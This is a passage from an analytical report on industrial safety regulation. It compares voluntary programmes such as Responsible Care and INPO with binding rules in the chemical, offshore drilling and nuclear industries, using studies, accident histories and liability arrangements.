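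If dirtier firms tend to join, though, a simple comparison of members with non-members may make the programme look worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in who joined, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for the whole company to meet the codes, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They also used whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

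Without this correction, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. The correction reduced the difference to 3–5%, which was not statistically significant, so most of the gap came from which firms joined. The 95% confidence interval for the programme's effect ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit was probably small.

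In several versions of the analysis that let the effect vary over time, membership raised pollution per employee by 7–9%. The average plant was cutting it by 6% a year, so joining offset more than a year of progress. The version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, estimates an average increase of 15.9% in total toxicity-weighted pollution. The size of the increase depends on the sample and method, and on the assumption that a company does not spread cleaner technology from one of its plants to another, which is questionable for a firm like Dow.

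### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants were larger and dirtier, and perhaps more dangerous to begin with. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air rules already forced it to control. A company with a high share had more reason to join, because it could meet the pollution code at little extra cost. The share should not affect accidents directly, since filtering exhaust gases does not stop explosions. They estimated that membership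 prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

That figure is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents, or roughly 30%. Even that reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

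The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In their sample the accident rate was 0.81 per 100 plants for members and 0.64 for non-members, about half the rates in the earlier study. The samples differ, but a similar fall in both groups suggests an industry-wide cause, such as new technology or the federal safety rule of 1992.

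Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, suggest that a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because of who bears the loss. An accident destroys the company's own equipment, at an average cost of $26 million in the industry studies they cite, and can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can also prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, whereas cutting emissions usually means buying new equipment. Where no rule limits a pollutant, the company may save nothing by releasing less of it.

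This fits Shavell's model, in which a firm takes more care when it expects to pay for more of the harm, but it is only one explanation of two results that rest on different statistical methods. If it is right, companies should restrain themselves least where the harm is greatest. A company bears most of the cost of a $26 million fire, but Union Carbide paid for only a small part of the harm at Bhopal. A company therefore has less reason to pay for precautions that matter mainly in the worst case, such as storing less of a toxic chemical or keeping it away from housing, than for those that help against both kinds of accident, such as maintaining alarms and valves.

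### Outside auditors

In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other companies, but the reviewers did not check whether a plant was obeying the law. The association approved independent certification in June 2002. That year the programme's vice president told the Duke Chronicle that Responsible Care was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification became compulsory for members in 2005, about twenty years after Bhopal. They had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

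Third-party certification seems to have made little difference to accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the change in members' accident records after 2005 with the change at other plants. They found no significant effect in a sample of 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. However, accidents are rare, and their larger 2014 sample contained only 150 accidents in sixteen years, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

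Emissions happen every year, so researchers have much more to measure. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible effect on emissions either. One likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting goals and still set easy ones.

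The industry reports progress. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members had cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and their sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39%. The council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reports that the most serious class of leaks, fires and explosions had fallen by 22% and distribution incidents by 35%. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) puts the reduction in distribution incidents since 2017 lower, at 26%.

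These are the industry's own claims, and they compare members only with their own past. That is a problem because members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, when other companies' emissions fell at least as fast. The American Chemistry Council does say that its members have a lower injury rate than the chemical sector as a whole, but it does not appear to adjust for differences between companies. Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because most injuries come from falls and other everyday accidents.

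### The binding rules

Binding rules developed alongside the voluntary programme. Some came sooner than it did and others much later.

| Measure | Start | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso directives (Europe) | 1982; revised 1996 and 2012 | Prevention policies; safety reports and emergency plans at larger sites | National inspectors |
| Toxics Release Inventory (US) | Law in 1986; first reports in 1988 | Public figures on toxic releases | EPA |
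| Responsible Care (US, voluntary) | 1989 | Management codes | Members themselves; outside auditors from 2005 |
| Process safety rule (US) | 1992 | Hazard analysis, training and maintenance | Workplace safety regulator |
| Risk management rule (US) | Issued in 1996; plans due in 1999 | Similar precautions, plus worst-case and emergency plans | EPA |

In August 1985 a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed a law the next year that created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law requires chemical plants to report their releases but not to reduce them. It applies to plants with at least ten employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

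James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Two years later, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This market response depended on a rule that forced companies to disclose their releases. It is unclear how much of the fall in emissions came from disclosure, because air pollution law also became stricter and some companies may have changed how they estimated their releases.

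Rules on accidents took longer. In October 1989, the month the association ratified Responsible Care, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Another at an ARCO chemical plant nearby killed 17 the following July. Later in 1990 Congress ordered two rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued its process safety rule in 1992. The EPA had until November 1993 to write a rule protecting the public but didn't issue it until June 1996, and plants then had three years to comply. Both explosions were the kind of accident that OSHA's rule addresses, but nobody can show that either rule would have prevented them.

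The EPA rule applies to any site that holds more than a set amount of a listed substance. The operator must work out what the worst possible leak would do, review past accidents, plan with local emergency services and file a summary with the agency. Requirements are lightest for processes that have had no recent accident affecting people off site and whose worst possible leak could not reach a home, school or hospital. For the most dangerous processes, the operator must also follow a prevention programme almost identical to OSHA's.

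The European Community adopted its first directive on major accidents in 1982, two years before Bhopal and six years after a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. After Bhopal, it lowered the amounts of several toxic gases, including methyl isocyanate, that a site could hold before the rules applied. The current directive covers about 12,000 sites. It requires governments to inspect sites regularly, consider the distance between dangerous plants and housing, and prohibit operation where precautions are seriously deficient. It is hard to say how many accidents the directives have prevented, because Europe has no comparable group of unregulated plants.

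Safety rules can also leave out dangerous materials. In 2001 an ammonium nitrate explosion killed 31 people at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France. The plant was subject to the Seveso rules, but they did not properly cover the substandard material that exploded. The European Union extended the rules to that material in 2003. Ammonium nitrate also caused the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, which killed 15 people. The EPA has since rewritten its rule several times without adding ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated substances.

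### The American rules in 2026

After the West explosion, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and in January 2017 the EPA issued stricter requirements, including independent audits after accidents and, in some industries, a study of whether safer technology was available. The next administration paused the key provisions, and in 2019 it repealed most of the new prevention measures. According to the EPA, most of the paused provisions never took effect. The Biden administration restored and extended the prevention measures in March 2024, with most deadlines in 2027.

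On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken many of these requirements. The 1996 requirements would remain, but existing plants would no longer have to study safer technology. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save about $235–240 million a year, including some $169 million from not having to adopt safer technology. Spencer Fane's *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026) reports that the comment period had closed by August and that a final rule was due later in the year.

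The EPA's main argument is that no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidents. Rules should have to justify their cost, but there has been little chance to collect such data on the disputed provisions. Operators have also had to prepare for requirements that changed with each administration. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3–5 billion a year. Preventing 5–8% of those losses would be worth as much as the proposed savings. This comparison is rough because the EPA rule also covers refineries, food plants and waterworks, and does not cover many chemical accidents.

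In October 2026 the EPA also delayed a separate rule on chemical spills into water, moving the deadline for response plans at high-risk sites from June 2027 to June 2030 (Waters 2026, *Hazardous Spill Planning*). The agency estimated how much companies would save from the delay, but gave no comparable estimate of the benefits that people living nearby could lose.

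## Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

The American chemical industry got its voluntary programme and its main safety rules within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. In offshore drilling, the gap was much longer. The US regulator considered requiring safety management systems in 1991 but accepted a voluntary industry standard instead. It made the standard compulsory only in 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico that April killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in US history.

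### A rule postponed

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated drilling in federal waters. It inspected every platform once a year, mostly to check equipment. In 1989 it asked the Marine Board, a panel of outside experts, to review these inspections. The board found that a company could comply with the regulations without operating safely. The same year, an internal task force recommended that MMS require every operator (the company in charge of a well or platform) to have a safety management system.

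An equipment rule requires a company to fit a certain valve and test it at set intervals, and an inspector can check this against a list. A safety management system covers how the company makes decisions. The operator must identify what could go wrong, write procedures for dangerous work, train people to follow them, maintain critical equipment, investigate accidents and audit the whole system. It must also control changes, so if engineers alter the plan for closing a well, for example, someone has to reassess the hazards before the crew goes ahead. An equipment checklist would not catch a bad decision about such a change. By some estimates, human and organisational errors lie behind up to 80% of accidents.

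MMS outlined a possible requirement in July 1991. Many commenters asked it to wait for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, to write a voluntary standard, which API published as Recommended Practice 75 in May 1993. In *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994), MMS postponed a rule for two years to see how many companies would adopt the standard. It also mentioned the option of requiring a system only in deep water or the Arctic, where drilling is harder. After another year's trial, MMS announced in *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) that the system would stay voluntary as long as progress across the industry was satisfactory. It said that the vast majority of operators were adopting the system in earnest, and promised firmer action against poor performers.

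Adoption seems to have weakened once the threat of a rule had faded. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production said they had a system, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule from the agency that briefly replaced MMS. That figure had fallen to about 60% by 2006. In 2009, only 54% of operators had a system, and some of those systems were incomplete. Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict such a fall if companies had adopted the standard partly to head off a rule. But companies reported the 1998 figure themselves, and the later ones may not be comparable. BOEMRE also assumed in 2010 that all the most active operators already had a system, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 figure.

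In May 2006, MMS reopened the question of whether to require management systems. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (2006) reviewed 310 incidents from 2003 and 2004 that had killed 13 people and injured 97. It linked 159 of them to operating procedures and 124 to the condition of equipment, both of which a management system covers. In June 2009, MMS proposed to require four parts of the API standard. Most comments favoured keeping the system voluntary. The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, gave a presentation comparing the proposal to a hurricane because both were disruptive and costly to recover from. The comment period closed in September 2009, seven months before the disaster.

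### The blowout

The Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploration well called Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP was the operator, Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew, and Halliburton cemented the well. A crew holds back oil and gas with heavy drilling mud until cement has sealed the bottom of the well. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test indicated that the cement had not sealed the well, but the crew misread the result and began replacing the mud with lighter seawater. Gas rushed up the well and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed for closing the well in an emergency, failed to seal it.

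Oil flowed for 87 days. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports an official estimate of 4.9 million barrels, compared with about 250,000 from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989. A federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the sea, a lower figure partly because ships had collected some of the oil. By 2018 BP put its total bill at about $65 billion, including more than $14 billion for the response and clean-up.

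### Why liability did not deter BP

Federal law at the time capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, about a thousandth of what BP eventually paid. The cap covered economic losses and harm to natural resources, but not clean-up costs or fines. It did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. BP soon said it would not rely on the cap, and in 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent.

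BP would have had good reason to be careful even if it had expected the cap to hold. The well was costing it roughly $1 million a day, so a shortcut that saved one day was worth taking only if it raised the chance of a $65 billion loss by less than 1 in 65,000. If BP had expected to pay only the $14 billion for clean-up, the limit would have been 1 in 14,000. The company was worth about $180 billion before the accident, so it could pay, but many smaller operators in the Gulf would have been judgment-proof.

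Probably no one at BP did this calculation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP's risk assessment for Macondo covered more common problems, such as stuck pipe, but left out a blowout. The presidential commission on the spill similarly concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that officials made a series of decisions that saved the companies time and money without fully appreciating the dangers.

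Before Deepwater Horizon, BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period it had three serious accidents within two weeks at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, an explosion that killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery, and the largest spill ever recorded on Alaska's North Slope. As in the chemical industry, injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of disaster. BP also largely insured itself, so no outside insurer had much reason to check its wells.

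Liability payments covered much of the damage, but the threat of liability could not make BP guard against a danger its staff had not listed. The House of Representatives voted in July 2010 to remove the liability cap, but the Senate never passed the bill. The cap has since risen only with inflation, to about $168 million in 2023.

### The British safety case

Britain had changed its approach after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found no procedure for handing over between shifts and a permit system that workers often ignored. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he made 106 recommendations, including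 compulsory safety cases and the transfer of safety enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. The safety case rules took effect in 1993, nearly five years after the disaster.

In a safety case, the operator identifies each way a major accident could happen on an installation, assesses how likely and how serious it would be, and describes the equipment, procedures and staffing that will control it. The operator must show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator must accept the case before operations begin (*Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Oil & Gas Journal), and inspectors can then hold the company to its own plan.

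| | Equipment rules | US management system rule | British safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Fit and test listed equipment | Run a system with 13 listed parts | Show that major risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
| Main check | Inspections | Audits of the system | Acceptance before work starts, then inspections |
| Main weakness | Misses bad decisions | Lets the company decide which risks are acceptable | Needs a regulator skilled enough to challenge the company |

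From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, according to the legal scholar Jacqueline Weaver. The presidential commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. That is plausible, since many of the same companies work in both regions, but the regions also differ in their workforces and working conditions. The European figure includes Norway, which has its own form of regulation, and ordinary accidents, rather than catastrophes, may account for most of the gap.

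No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since the rules took effect, but this too is weak evidence that they work. One such disaster happened in the 21 years from 1967, when British offshore gas production began, to 1988. At that rate, the chance of no further disaster in the 33 years since 1993 would still be about one in five.

There have also been close calls. In 2003 a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane. The wind was strong and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine. Australia, too, already required safety cases when its Montara well blew out in August 2009 and leaked oil for about ten weeks, although a different regulator oversaw the well's design.

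### Would a compulsory system have prevented the blowout?

A compulsory version of the API standard probably would not have prevented the blowout by itself. Many of BP and Transocean's existing policies would have satisfied the 2010 rule, according to Chemical Safety Board investigators cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB*, but the companies did not apply those policies at Macondo. The standard was also weak. It described what operators "should" do, set no goal for reducing risk, and covered safety in general instead of focusing on major accidents. The 2010 rule placed the duty on operators, but the crew of Transocean, a contractor, made some of the critical mistakes.

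There is a reasonable case that a rule in force since the mid-1990s might have helped prevent the accident. In its last days at the well, BP changed its plan for closing the well several times without a formal risk assessment, which procedures for controlling changes are supposed to prevent. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the accident would have been less likely if BP and Transocean had followed good practice. The rule would have let MMS penalise companies that ignored their own procedures, and years of audits might have changed how they worked.

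But MMS was poorly placed to enforce such a rule. The National Academies cite the commission's finding that MMS had too few people with the necessary expertise and that its regulations did not adequately address the risks of deepwater drilling. MMS also leased out the seabed and collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it regulated. The commission concluded that MMS had come to prioritize revenue at the expense of safety, and called for an independent safety authority. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before the Fukushima accident.

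Even so, the rule was cheap enough to be worth trying. BOEMRE estimated that a moderately active operator would spend $225,000 a year on maintaining its system. If 100 operators had each spent that much for the 19 years from 1991 to 2010, the total would have been about $430 million, or 0.7% of BP's bill for the accident. A 1% chance of preventing the accident would have justified that expense. The industry complained that the agency had greatly underestimated the costs, but even at ten times the estimate, a 7% chance would have been enough. The largest operators would have spent more, about $1.7 million a year each, but the agency believed they all had systems already.

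### Since 2010

BOEMRE issued the final rule in October 2010, less than six months after the blowout. It could move much faster than Britain had because API had already written the standard and MMS had proposed in 2009 to require four parts of it. BOEMRE adopted the whole standard. The rule took effect on 15 November 2010 and gave operators a year to comply. The agency could fine companies that broke it and bar the worst offenders from operating.

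The government also stopped most new deepwater drilling from May to October 2010. It estimated that the halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000–12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, including jobs at companies that had no part in the accident. No one knows whether the halt prevented another blowout.

A 2013 revision gave workers the authority to stop unsafe work and required more independent audits. Blowouts did not clearly become less likely in the first few years. Operators lost control of wells eight times in 2013 and seven times in 2014, about as often as before the disaster. But most such events are minor, and there are so few each year that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. The Chemical Safety Board wrote in 2016 that audits still suggested a culture of minimal compliance.

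Regulators issued a separate rule in 2016 with stricter requirements for blowout preventers and well monitoring. The first Trump administration loosened parts of it in 2019, leaving about 80% of its provisions unchanged, and the Biden administration tightened it again in 2023.

The reform of the regulator has also proved reversible. After the spill, the Obama administration split MMS into three agencies, so that the people enforcing safety rules no longer worked for those selling leases or collecting revenue. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus. Democrats and environmental groups objected that this undid a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation, saying the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

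In August 2026 the merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, proposed easing a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. It was the Trump administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The Interior Department says it will maintain strong safety and environmental oversight (Oil and Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The accident record is little help in judging the proposal, because Shell, the last company to explore American Arctic waters with a floating rig, left in 2015, before the rule took effect.

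## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling used American nuclear power as its main model for how oil companies might police one another. The companies that run US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and all of them belong to it. INPO inspects and grades their plants, and has helped force out executives who ran them badly.

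On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain from one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew noticed in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

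Before the accident, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission on the accident called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. INPO opened two months later.

The utilities had a strong motive to join, because another accident could turn the public and Congress against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. They could also cooperate more easily than the chemical companies in Responsible Care, because there were far fewer utilities and most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

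### Inspections, grades and premiums

In 2010 a typical INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks on site watching people work and testing crews in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage plants to tick boxes.

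INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and lost output. It charges less for plants with good grades and expects its customers to belong to INPO. In 2010 NEIL could read the grades at INPO's offices but not take copies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, NEIL now gets copies of the evaluation reports.

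Today INPO monitors plant data continuously and sends smaller teams to better-performing plants. Its budget is about $110 million a year, or roughly $1.2 million per US reactor. It pays industry salaries, so it has avoided the shortage of expertise that weakened the offshore drilling regulator.

INPO's penalties are limited. It can press a company's chief executive, then the board, and finally suspend the company's membership, whereas the NRC can close the plant. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and the company does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO withholds its grades from the public, arguing that secrecy keeps plant staff frank. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether a body funded by the industry can judge the industry impartially.

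### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by TMIA, a local campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge the company with a violation.

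INPO was dissatisfied with Philadelphia Electric's response. It scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters setting out its concerns. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company wrote a recovery plan, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The reactors restarted in 1989.

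This is good evidence that INPO could judge a company's management and that other companies would back it against one of their own. But the plant kept running for 27 months after INPO's first warning, which the people living nearby did not know about. INPO had no power to stop the reactors, and the NRC, which did, had treated a sleeping operator as a minor matter. Philadelphia Electric also had to take INPO's opinion of its recovery plan seriously because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

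### Why did reactors become safer?

In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns. Since the late 1990s the average has been below one a year. The oil spill commission reported that radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, whereas in the chemical industry they could. The NRC also became stricter at almost the same time. According to the economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, it demanded better control rooms and training in 1980, inspected plants more often, and by the late 1980s was keeping some unsafe plants shut for years.

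*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some separate evidence on the regulator's contribution. It found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, with a 10% longer review associated with about 4% fewer events. The result holds after controlling for many other differences between plants, though a long review may also be a sign of something harder to measure, such as a cautious builder.

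Sources disagree about recent trends. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. In Gallier's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said the industry had beaten every year's target so far. The account of INPO in the NRC report says the goal is proving challenging and that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. Outsiders can't easily check, because INPO keeps its plant-level results private.

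Making small failures rarer may not greatly reduce the danger from the largest ones. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that nuclear accidents had become rarer, but the share that became very costly had not changed significantly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated a rate of 0.002–0.003 events per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. It found that moderate losses had become less common since Three Mile Island, while extreme losses remained as possible as before.

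Suppose one accident in fifty becomes a disaster. If better management cuts accidents from ten a year to one, disasters fall from one every five years to one every fifty. This large gain comes entirely from preventing accidents. The containment buildings and emergency plans meant to stop an accident from growing would be no more effective than before. These studies rely on a handful of extreme cases from very different kinds of plant, so they provide little evidence about American reactors in particular.

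### Reactors run for profit

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from its customers. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept whatever they saved, so some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

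Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing two changes:

effect of sale = (change at plants that were sold) − (change at plants that were not)

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of industry-wide changes, such as a new NRC rule. The analysis also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology. The median sale took place in 2001. Compared with the other plants, the sold ones had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

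*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it also raised operating efficiency by about 10 percentage points, mainly because outages became fewer and shorter. The extra output was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

The cost of an outage plausibly explains both results. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells almost $1 million of electricity a day, and most of its costs continue when it stops. An owner who bears that loss has good reason to maintain the equipment. But Hausman points out that part of the incentive comes from the regulator, because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe. The effect might disappear under weaker rules, or at a plant that is about to close anyway.

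In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that profit-seeking owners did no worse is stronger than the evidence that they did better, and none of it measures the risk of a catastrophe.

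### Who would pay for an accident

Private companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could have bankrupted them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability to encourage investment, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains. In return, operators must arrange compensation in advance. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the amounts for the first two layers below, and *Senate Report 109-99* describes the surcharge and what happens above the cap.

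| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | The insurer of the plant that had the accident |
| Industry pool | About $15 billion | Operators of all 95 large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | About $750 million | The same operators, up to 5% more |
| Above the cap | Not fixed | Congress decides |

Operators pay into the pool only after an accident, in yearly instalments. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for a rival's mistake, which gives it a financial reason to care how others run their plants. The arrangement depends on those companies being able to pay. A report hosted by the campaign group Riverkeeper (2011) warned that changes in plant ownership were eroding the financial safeguards. One danger is that an owner can put each reactor in a separate company with few other assets.

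Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for the damage above it. The value of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If one cost $160 billion, about what Japan expects to spend on Fukushima, the US scheme would leave some $144 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the expected uncovered loss is $14 million a year for each reactor, or about 4–5% of what a large reactor earns. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $144,000.

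The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which suggests the higher figure. But no American power plant uses the Chernobyl design, and engineers' estimates for US plants are much lower. Economists' estimates of the subsidy have differed just as widely. Dubin and Rothwell, who had examined the act's effect on safety incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

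Defenders of Price-Anderson reply that few other industries arrange anything like $16 billion in advance. The owner of a large dam could also cause more damage than it could pay for, and no pool of dam owners would cover the rest. Defenders are right that victims would probably get more under Price-Anderson than from a bankrupt utility, but the subsidy remains, because the operator still avoids paying for the worst accidents.

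In theory, insurers could act as private regulators by inspecting plants and charging careless ones more. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the general case for this, and *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) replies that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Nuclear insurance partly supports both views. Insurers do inspect reactors, and the NRC requires plants to have property insurance, so NEIL could badly hurt a company by refusing to cover it. But NEIL relies heavily on INPO to judge how well a plant is run. The liability insurer's exposure stops at $500 million, so it has little reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

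### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for about 6 metres. Water flooded the emergency generators and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes. Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, while the national government has linked one to radiation. By 2023 the national government expected the accident to cost ¥23.4 trillion.

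In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assumption to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima plant. That July a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method before the company built any defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami struck the plant.

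A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years, so it would not have been ready by March 2011. Watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground would have taken much less time. Another company, Japan Atomic Power, had raised the wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished when the tsunami struck, but enough pumps survived to keep two generators running.

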